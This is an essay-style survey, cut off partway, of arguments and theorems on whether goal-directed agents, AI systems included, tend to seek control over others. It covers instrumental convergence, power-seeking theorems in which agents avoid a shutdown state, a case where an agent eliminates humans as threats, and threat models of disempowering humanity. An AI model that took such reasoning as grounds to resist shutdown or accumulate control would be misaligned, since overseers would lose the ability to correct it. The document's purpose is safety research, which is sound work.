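# Do goal-directed agents tend to dominate one another? The case for and against treating control as a base drive

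## What it means to say that agents tend to dominate

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. People, firms and some AI systems fit this definition. Such an agent may do better by controlling the agents around it than by trading with them or leaving them alone. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how often this is true, and about whether designers should treat control as a base drive of capable agents. The worry predates computers, since Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would attack one another out of fear. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would acquire drives to protect itself and gather resources.

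Suppose two delivery robots owned by rival firms share one charging station. They can take turns or trade slots, such as one tonight for one tomorrow. Or one robot can change the station's access code and lock the other out. Each robot's only instruction is to deliver as many parcels as possible, with no mention of the other robot.

### Goals, control and domination

Delivering parcels is the robot's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. Charging is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means. Control is the ability to determine outcomes, including outcomes that depend on what other agents do. (The word has a narrower use in Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, which deals with machines acting for different owners, as these robots do. There "control" concerns whether a machine acts in line with its own owner's preferences.)

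Philosophers often use "power" to mean something close to control. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A robot with a bigger battery has more power in this sense because it can reach more addresses. This is control over things, and its rival loses nothing. If the robot sets a new access code on a charger its rival uses, it gains control over another agent, because what the rival can do tomorrow now depends on what the first robot chooses. The charger is also a thing, and holding its code gives control over other agents only as long as they need to charge there.

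One agent dominates another when it has lasting control over the other's options and the other cannot undo that control. An agent that alone holds the station's code dominates its rival, even if it opens the station to the rival every evening, but parking in the charging bay for one night is not domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) surveys the views of neorepublican political philosophers, who hold that a slave-owner who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he liked. They also count domination as an injustice. The definition used here leaves that out, since the question is whether agents tend to dominate, not whether it is permissible.

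The same philosophers ran into a problem called "cheap domination". If any capacity to interfere is enough, then a roomful of students who could gang up on their professor dominates the professor, and nearly everybody dominates nearly everybody. Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally matched gunslingers is a harder case. Each could permanently end the other's choices by killing him, and Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other. Under the definition above, neither dominates the other, at least until one of them fires, because neither has a lasting hold over the other. Claims about power can become trivial in the same way. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's complaint that if "power" just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then of course power is useful. If domination must last and the other agent must be unable to undo it,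 then "agents tend to dominate" is a claim that could turn out false.

### Two readings of "base drive"

A base drive is a tendency that is present by default. On the first reading, it is an instrumental goal that most final goals support. Omohundro (2013), in *rational agents have universal drives*, uses the word this way. He calls certain instrumental subgoals drives because they appear in a wide variety of systems, and he describes drives as "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". On the second reading, a base drive is a motive in its own right, which persists even when control serves no other goal.

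While the charger is scarce, a robot of either kind might change the code, and an observer could not tell them apart. Now suppose the city installs a dozen more chargers. A robot that sought control only to make deliveries stops bothering with the code and would give it up for a small favour. A robot with a motive to control keeps guarding a station it no longer needs, giving up deliveries to do so. But the first robot might reasonably keep the code in case the new chargers break down, so the behaviour shows which reading is right only when control is useless and the robot has good reason to believe that it is.

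The remedies also depend on whether control is a means or a motive. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes option control (shaping what an agent is able to do) from motivation control (shaping what it wants). If a robot seeks control only as a means, the owners can often make the behaviour pointless through option control, such as adding chargers or a booking system that neither robot can alter. If control is itself a motive, the same measures may block one way of seeking it and leave the robot looking for another.

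An agent can also come to value a means for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Similarly, a robot that had trained only where chargers were scarce might come to value the code itself. Thorstad doubts that this generalises, since many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because a model that can explain a mistake may still make it.

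### Four claims that need separate evidence

The statement that agents tend to dominate one another often runs together four claims:

1. Control is useful for most final goals.
2. One agent's gain in control is another agent's loss.
3. Rational agents end up trying to dominate one another.
4. Designers should assume that their systems will try.

The claim that control is useful for most goals can be addressed by a theorem that doesn't involve a second agent. Tarsney imagines an agent whose final goal is drawn at random and asks which of two situations it would choose. If one situation offers everything the other does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it. But real choices usually add some options and remove others, and then the agent's preference can depend on its goal. An agent that finds most outcomes excellent mainly wants the power to rule out the few bad ones, while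 an agent that finds most outcomes worthless wants the power to make its rare favourites more likely. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power fits every such agent. The claim is therefore partly true, and how far it holds depends on the choices an agent actually faces.

None of this shows that one agent gains power at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that whoever suggests a topping gets it. Each of them has absolute power over the order, without anyone losing out. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer. Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal, meaning one that agents with very different final goals would share. Stavrianos set out to extend the power theorems to several agents because the existing results covered only one,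 and the idea that advanced agents would "fight over resources" had no formal statement. Evidence on this point has to come from models with at least two agents, where one can measure how each agent's gain affects the other.

Thorstad disputes the inference that agents will pursue control because it is useful to them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, an agent may find control very useful and still not seek it, or seek a little and stop well short of domination.

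Carlsmith breaks the decision into parts, using the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She thinks her chance of success is about one half, and if she succeeds she must live on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is with her ordinary job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. The robots' choice can be analyzed in a similar way. Suppose a night of sharing is worth 3 to a robot, a successful lockout is worth 5, and a failed attempt, which gets the robot barred from the station, is worth 0. Attempting a lockout is then better than sharing only if the chance of success is above 60 percent, and any aversion to tampering raises that threshold.

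The calculation changes when one agent is far stronger than the rest. Carlsmith points out that if an agent is almost certain to succeed by many different routes, it no longer has to fear failure and can probably find a route it does not mind taking, so even a slight preference for having control may be enough to motivate it. Tarsney similarly finds that the usefulness of power predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and perhaps rather little about agents with many competitors. So when agents are close to equals, as the two robots are, the usefulness of power is weaker evidence that one will try to dominate the other.

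Someone can think domination unlikely and still accept that designers should assume it as a precaution. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Given the stakes, a much smaller chance might be enough. The drawbacks of a precaution also matter. A station whose code no robot can change is easy to build, and worth building even if lockouts are rare. But whether it makes sense to equip each robot to lock the other out first depends on how the other side responds.

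### The game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Game Theory Week 1*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a game by its players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff matrix can show all of this for two players. Here is one for the robots, with the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 also used in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff.

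| | B shares | B locks out |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A locks out** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by locking B out. If B tries to lock A out, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by trying to lock B out too, since the two then spend the night resetting each other's codes and hardly charge. Locking B out is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the strategy that is best whatever the other player does. The term is unrelated to domination. Both robots in this game play their dominant strategy and neither dominates the other, and in a different game the dominant strategy could be to help.

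A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual lockout is one, since a robot that switched to sharing would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. It is also the only one here, because an equilibrium in strictly dominant strategies must be unique (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, *Dominant Strategies*). Yet both robots would prefer that both share. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

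A game's equilibrium does not always predict how people will play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not settle into the equilibrium of constant defection. Repetition changes the incentives, and people do not always reason all the way to an equilibrium.

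Trade alone does not resolve the robots' dilemma. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose has a red cap but prefers blue. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both would be better off swapping than keeping their caps. Promising tomorrow's slot in return for tonight's has the same problem unless something makes the robots keep the promise. Suppose, however, that either robot can call the night off, leaving both to charge elsewhere for a payoff of 2. Mutual lockout is then no longer an equilibrium, because either robot could leave and get 2 instead of 1. Sharing is not an equilibrium either, because locking out a robot that shares still yields 5.

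Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a constant-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player gains only what the other loses. The robots would be playing one if they competed for a single fixed bonus and cared about nothing else. In a common-payoff game every player gets the same payoff, so their only problem is to coordinate. This would be the robots' situation if one firm owned both and counted only total deliveries. The prisoner's dilemma lies between these extremes. The totals in the matrix are 6, 5 and 2, so the robots have something to gain by agreeing.

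The stag hunt lies between them too. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is best if the other cooperates, and defecting is best if the other defects. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the robots' matrix produces one. Imagine that the two firms carry parcels for each other, so that a stranded rival means lost business:

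| | B shares | B locks out |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A locks out** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither strategy is dominant now, and mutual sharing and mutual lockout are both equilibria. Which one the robots reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that B shares, then A expects 5*p* from sharing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from locking B out, so sharing is better when *p* is above one third. If lockout were safer, giving a robot 4 when it alone locks the other out and 3 when both do, sharing would be better only when *p* is above three quarters.

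This affects what designers should assume about rival robots. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that expects the rival robot to attempt a lockout programs its own robot no differently, because attempting a lockout is the better move anyway. In the stag hunt, the expectation can cause the bad outcome. If both firms expect a lockout and program their robots to attempt one, each robot gets 1 instead of the 5 it could have had, and the lockouts confirm what each firm expected of the other.

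## The argument from a single agent: Omohundro's drives and the power theorems

The case for treating control as a base drive began with an agent that has no rivals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, published early 2008) set out to show that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He argues that a goal-seeking system will have a drive to model its own workings and improve itself. As it improves, it will clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Almost any such system will then protect its utility function from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

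Every drive on this list concerns the system itself or its resources, and none is a drive to control other agents. A delivery robot that needs more electricity could buy a solar panel, rent a second charger or lock its rival out of the charger they use. Omohundro's list does not favour any of these options over the others.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal may lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could do so after making them, in order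 to keep rechecking the count, as long as checking doesn't require it to give up anything it cares about.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people with most of their goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. His thesis is therefore about base drives only on the first reading.

Bostrom's argument for an unlimited appetite for resources concerns a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. Agents competing with others of similar power may find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile, and he warns that strategic considerations could qualify his examples in ways nobody yet fully understands. The presence of other agents can even encourage restraint, since an agent that misses out on deals because nobody trusts it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let others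 verify the change. But Bostrom also concludes that an agent with a goal like calculating digits of pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats if it could, and he adds in a footnote that humans might be such threats. This is the closest his argument comes to domination, and it depends on the agent being strong enough to succeed.

### Taking resources from a place the agent does not care about

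Some critics replied that a powerful agent would prefer to trade with people, or would leave them alone because there are plenty of resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to test these replies. Their universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it picks the best plan it can carry out.

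Suppose the rival's depot is one region, and our robot doesn't care what happens there. The robot can deliver 20 parcels with its own electricity and 25 if it also draws on the depot's, and drawing on the depot gives back whatever resources it uses up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and prove that in such a case every optimal plan takes resources from the depot. The result still holds if the robot cares a little about the depot. If the difference between the depot's best and worst states is worth 3 parcels to the robot, 25 still beats 20 plus 3. If it is worth 6 parcels, the theorem no longer applies, and the robot may leave the depot alone.

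They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region, and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it cares about the region, it leaves at most one 0 there. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and wanted some other pattern would lose that pattern.

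The abundance reply fails in this model because having more resources elsewhere gives the agent no reason to forgo the ones in a given region. The agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more resources than it gained, or if it cares enough about the region. The trade reply is stronger, because the agent trades as long as trading yields more than force or other means would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect this only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

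But the modeller has to specify whether force gains the agent more than trade. The theorem only requires that the agent draw resources from the region, and buying electricity from the depot would count. In the model, the depot's owner, who might change the locks or retaliate, is part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only by assuming that the first agent can somehow predict the results of its actions, whether or not other agents are present.

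### Why most goals favour having more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what is true of most possible goals, without using regions. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*.

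Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left road leads to bay A, and the right road leads to a junction with roads to bays B, C and D. Once the robot enters a bay, it stays there. We don't know the robot's goal, so we draw the reward of each state uniformly at random between 0 and 1. We also assume the robot is so patient that only its final bay matters. Each of the four bays is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot should go left for a quarter of the goals and right for the other three quarters.

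This calculation concerns which road is best. Turner and colleagues define POWER, in capitals, to measure how well an agent can do from a state on average over many goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R* is a reward function drawn from the chosen distribution, and *V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for *R* collects starting from state *s*. E is the average over reward functions in the distribution. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If γ is 0.9 and the robot can reach a bay worth 0.75 in one step, the discounted rewards from then on add up to 6.75, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives back 0.75.

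In bay A the robot has no choices left, so its POWER there is the average of a single random draw, or 1/2. At the junction it can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. The right road leads to more POWER, and it is the better road for 3/4 of the goals. These two figures of 3/4 measure different things. If we drew rewards between 0 and 10 instead, POWER at the junction would be 7.5, but the right road would still be better for 3/4 of the goals.

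Results like this could be an accident of how one draws the goals. If every goal in the distribution rewarded only bay A, then going left would always be best. To deal with this, Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument:

1. Take any goal that makes A the best bay, and swap the rewards of A and B.
2. The new goal makes B the best bay, so it favours going right.
3. Different starting goals produce different new goals, since repeating the swap restores the original.
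4. So among all the ways of shuffling a goal's rewards between states, those that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right.

In the example we can also swap A with C, or A with D. Each goal that favours left then has three partners that favour right, which gives the three quarters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the bays in 24 ways, and 18 of them favour the right road. The general theorem is weaker. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, up to relabelling, then at least as many shuffles favour the side with more options as favour the other.

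Being switched off is like bay A in this respect. Models often represent it as a single state with no exits, while an agent that stays on can end up in many different states. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid ending up in the off state. In their Pac-Man example, most reward functions make it optimal for the player not to be eaten right away by a ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

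These results are about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real agents are rarely optimal, and the definition of POWER can overstate how much power they have. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about rather than the optimal one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems to a wide range of decision-making procedures that designers can point at different targets, and finds that a larger share of the possible settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

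These results don't establish how one agent's pursuit of power affects other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They acknowledge that they have no formal account of whether seeking POWER usually leaves other agents with less, or under what conditions. Later work has studied this question by computing POWER for more than one agent.

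### When more POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that the definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal for most goals. In one environment they describe, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals and north-east for two thirds.

One road map that produces these numbers has three places where a robot can settle: a hub, a depot and a yard. The north road goes to the hub, then on to the depot and the yard. The north-east road goes straight to the depot. There are no roads back. From the hub the robot can still reach all three places, and the best of three random draws averages 3/4. From the depot it can reach only two, and the best of two averages 2/3. But the hub is the best place for only a third of the goals, and going there first wastes a step for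 the rest.

The hub scores well because POWER averages how well the robot can do, and a wasted step makes almost no difference to a very patient robot. But an optimal robot avoids even a small waste, and for two thirds of the goals, visiting the hub wastes a step. The theorem about optimal choices is more reliable at a fork where the two roads lead to different places and the robot can't turn back. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Changing the code of a shared charger may be more like visiting the hub. If the robot would have got the slots it needed anyway, taking control of the station gives it more options but delays its deliveries.

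### Can power be ranked?

Both sets of theorems rely on particular assumptions about goals and environments. Tarsney tries to avoid most of these by using decision trees that contain both the agent's choices and chance events, and in which only the final outcome matters. An agent with random goals tends to choose a branch that offers everything another branch does and more. This becomes practically certain when the extra prospects extend the old ones in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants. The agent will then even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that branch. All-purpose resources such as money come close to extending an agent's prospects in this way.

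Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking exists depends on a choice between two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first power lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 has an expected value of 1 with the first power and 5/6 with the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 has an expected value of 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. So we can't rank either power above the other without knowing something about the agent's goals.

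Defenders of the thesis can answer that designers need to rank only a few choices, and that Tarsney's framework can rank one of the most important, staying on versus being switched off. If we assume that an agent that stays on could always do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened had it been switched off, then staying on offers every prospect that being switched off does. This reply works well for survival, but I would not extend it to control over other agents. A robot that locks out its rival gains charging slots but loses whatever the rival would have done for it willingly, such as lending it a spare battery.

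This loss matters less to an agent within reach of near-absolute power, since it could bring about almost any outcome without help. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about such agents. But other agents might stop such an agent from gaining that power, and a decision tree can represent their response only as a chance event with a given probability.

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly selected desires, and finds that rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. But Gallow does not find that the agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival, get smarter, develop technology or acquire resources. As Thorstad reports, Gallow adds that disempowering humans could reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact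 with.

The best reply is that Gallow's own third bias, towards having more choices later, is also a bias towards money and electricity if they give an agent those choices. Critics can also question how Gallow samples the agent's desires. In Gallow's set-up, how much the agent likes one possible world gives no information about how much it likes another, whereas a robot that likes delivering 100 parcels will presumably like delivering 101. Gallow has answered that anyone who rejects this probability distribution should propose another, which is a fair demand to make of both sides.

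Gallow's biases can also conflict when an agent is deciding whether to control another. Controlling an unpredictable rival leaves less to chance, but it may also remove options that only a free rival can offer. When a reader asked how the biases would balance out in a particular decision, Gallow admitted to having no idea.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of the thesis often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals, the second is that many agents will probably pursue it, and the third is that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs the third claim, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

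The informal argument's first premise is that people will build AI systems with goals they did not intend. Thorstad accepts that some systems will have slightly wrong goals, but a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is no threat. The argument works only if some systems have badly wrong goals. Thorstad doubts that capable systems will take crude instructions literally, and describes asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its refusal shows that it could recognise the problem, but is weaker evidence of what a system would do in the middle of a long task. Experiments with language-model agents test that more directly.

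Thorstad challenges the theorem of Turner and colleagues with a thought experiment called Dreamland. In it, a large network of states replaces the off state. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network, and all it does there is count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. So either designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will see that all these states are much alike. If it treats a thousand ways of counting sheep as one outcome, the number of states is a poor predictor of what it will do.

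I think defenders should accept the second option. Counting outcomes makes sense only when they differ in ways an agent might care about, and the things a running system can do differ from one another much more than the ways of counting sheep do. This keeps the conclusion about shutdown but requires an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need none.

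Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but this doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make that more likely. Similarly, if training reliably gives an AI system decent values, it doesn't matter how many shuffles of those values would be dangerous.

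Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this view, the share of possible goals that favour power matters to the extent that training misses its target in ways that nobody chose. How often that happens is an empirical question, which we can't settle by counting goals.

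Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what the agent pursues also matters less inside the model than outside it. An optimal policy pursues whatever is best according to the reward function, and that function can include a scruple against robbery if the states record how the agent got its money. So the theorem describes what ideal agents with most goals would pursue, but it doesn't show how many real agents have such scruples. A base drive on the first reading need not lead to catastrophe, so someone could agree with Thorstad about the third claim and still expect many agents to seek some control.

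### Why this is not yet domination

These arguments moderately support the first reading of "base drive". Staying in operation, keeping options open when a choice is irreversible, and taking resources that yield more than they take to acquire are useful for a wide range of final goals. If we know nothing else about a capable agent's goals, we should expect it to tend to do these things. The arguments don't support the second reading, because the agents in these models get reward from bays, parcels or bits, and never from control itself.

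The fork diagram does not show how the robot's choice affects its rival. The right road could stand for changing the code of the shared charger. Bays B, C and D would then be three times of night when the robot can charge if it holds the code, and A would be the one slot it gets if it shares. Three quarters of randomly drawn goals would favour changing the code. But the right road could equally stand for buying a bigger battery that lets the robot charge at any of the three times without affecting its rival. The diagram and every number calculated from it would be the same.

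The diagram includes the rival only as a fixed part of where the roads lead. The rival can't reset the code, refuse to trade the next day or lock the first robot out in advance. Those responses determine whether the first robot's control would last and whether the rival could undo it. To distinguish the code from the battery, we would need to let the rival choose its own policy and calculate its POWER as well.

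## When one agent's power costs another: a theorem and a set of gridworlds

Once the rival robot can respond, what the first robot can achieve depends on what the rival does, so a definition of POWER for several agents has to assume something about how the others behave. Turner first considered measuring how well an agent could do if everyone else tried their hardest to thwart it. That assumption doesn't fit the charging station well, because the rival there mostly wants to make its own deliveries. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos and Turner (2021) instead take the other players' strategies as given and measure how well one player could do in response.

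Their example is a team project. You have the most POWER if your teammates do whatever you want, and the least if they try to sabotage you. Usually their goals partly overlap with yours, so your POWER is somewhere in between.

### POWER against a given set of strategies

The formal setting is a Bayesian game, in which players have private information. Here each player's private information is its goal. Chance draws everyone's goals from a distribution that all the players know. The players then choose actions at the same time, and each receives a reward that depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. A strategy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every goal a player might have. If σ stands for the whole set of strategies, the POWER of player *i* is

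POWER(*i*, σ) = E[max *f*(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here *t* is the player's goal, *a* is an action, σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies, and *f* is the player's expected reward from that action. As in the single-agent definition, the formula finds the highest expected reward for each goal and averages over goals. It has no discount rate because the game lasts only one round.

The player's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so in a single round an agent can change the others' POWER but not its own. In the robots' prisoner's dilemma, when B shares, A's POWER is 5 whether A shares or locks B out. If A switches from sharing to locking B out, A's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and B's POWER drops from 5 to 1.

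### The constant-sum theorem

Suppose the players' rewards add up to the same number *c* for every combination of goals and actions. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' total POWER is then at least *c*, and that it equals *c* exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. For any goal, a player's best action earns at least as much as its actual strategy does, because the best of several numbers is never below their average.
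2. Averaging over goals, each player's POWER is at least its expected reward.
3. The players' expected rewards add up to *c*, because their actual rewards do so in every outcome. Total POWER is therefore at least *c*.
4. The two totals are equal only if no player's POWER exceeds its expected reward. In that case every player is already responding as well as it can to the others, which is what a Nash equilibrium is.

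Matching pennies is a simple case. Two players each lay down a coin. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the second wins 1 from the first, so *c* is 0. Suppose both always play heads. The first player wins 1 and can't do better. The second loses 1 but could have won 1 by playing tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, even though their winnings always sum to 0. If both instead choose heads or tails with equal probability, each wins 0 on average and can't do better by playing differently, so each has a POWER of 0 and the total is also 0.

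More generally, if the first player plays heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first player's POWER is |2*q* − 1| and the second's is |2*p* − 1|. If the first player plays heads three quarters of the time and the second plays heads half the time, the second player's POWER is 1/2 and the first's is 0. If the first player then switches to playing heads half the time, the second player's POWER falls to 0 and the first's stays at 0.

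Stavrianos and Turner explain the surplus as double counting. In a chess game between two beginners, either could win by playing perfectly while the other went on blundering, so both count as having the power to win, though only one can. As players improve, they lose the chance to exploit each other's mistakes. Stavrianos and Turner infer that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, and propose a general principle of "power-scarcity": one agent's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's.

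The theorem gives this principle limited support. As the players improve, the surplus above *c* shrinks, but no player gains what is lost. POWER also can't pass from one player to the other at equilibrium while the game stays the same, because in a two-player constant-sum game each player's expected reward is the same at every equilibrium. For one player to gain at the other's expense, the game has to change, as it does when a robot changes the charger's code. If two robots compete for a bonus worth 10 and changing the code raises the first robot's expected share from 5 to 8, its rival's POWER at equilibrium must fall from 5 to 2. But this follows from the bonus being fixed and doesn't depend on the theorem.

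The constant-sum condition also restricts the goals. With two players, each player's goal has to be the exact opposite of the other's, so drawing one robot's goal at random fixes the other's. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents whose goals have no particular relation to one another, and the theorem doesn't cover such agents.

### Is the theorem obvious?

Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, found the result "pretty obvious" because if one player plays better in a game where not everyone can win, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant under all strategies, and had not believed the theorem when Stavrianos first suggested it. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of POWER as the single-agent results. Shimi became somewhat more interested after working out where the surplus comes from, though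 he still thought one definition and one theorem were not much to go on.

Game theorists already had a name for the surplus, NashConv. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, define it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response. A player's POWER is its expected reward plus that possible gain, so total POWER in a constant-sum game is *c* plus NashConv. The theorem therefore restates the fact that NashConv is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

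Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, was bothered that total POWER increases as everybody plays worse. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total, so that a general decline in skill would leave nobody more powerful. Turner thought this would be misleading, because it would force a total that really varies to stay constant. Turner is right about the mathematics, since players who blunder do leave each other more opportunities. But Kokotajlo's concern is a good reason not to assume that players are fighting over something when POWER gets scarcer.

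The definition is more useful than the theorem because it also applies when interests overlap. In any game, total POWER equals total expected reward plus NashConv. At an equilibrium NashConv is zero, so total POWER equals total expected reward. In the robots' stag hunt, moving from the lockout equilibrium to the sharing one raises both A's and B's POWER from 1 to 5. Whether one agent's gain in POWER reduces the other's therefore depends on the game, and constant-sum games are an extreme case.

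Common-payoff games are the opposite extreme. Stavrianos and Turner suspect, without proving it, that total POWER is at its maximum in these games, with every player in its best case at once, but this is true only if the players have coordinated well. Suppose one firm owns both robots and earns 5 if they meet at the north depot, 1 if they meet at the south depot and nothing if they miss each other. If both are heading south, neither can raise the payoff by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although its best case is 5.

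Turner also mentions that POWER takes strategies as given, so it can't explain how one agent gets another to adopt a strategy that suits it. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One driver can bully the other into swerving by convincing him that he is going to tear off his own steering wheel. A one-round game also can't represent an agent that acts now to have more POWER later, which is what seeking power normally involves.

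### A human agent and an AI agent on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied agents that move step by step on a gridworld, a board of cells like a simplified chessboard. They worked at Gladstone AI, a company that Harris co-founded. Calculating POWER for two agents in such a world runs into a difficulty, because each agent's best policy depends on the other's and there may be several Nash equilibria that give different answers. Harris and Suo avoided this by training the agents one after the other:

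1. They draw a pair of reward functions, one for a "human" agent and one for an "AI" agent. Each function assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every joint position, meaning every combination of where the two agents stand.
2. The human agent learns its best policy while the AI agent moves at random.
3. They freeze the human agent's policy, and the AI agent learns the best policy against it.
4. They calculate how much reward each agent collects from each joint position onwards, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

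The order reflects an assumption about speed. People learn much faster than evolution changes their surroundings, so nature seems fixed to them. Harris and Suo expect powerful AI systems to learn so much faster than people that people will seem fixed to those systems.

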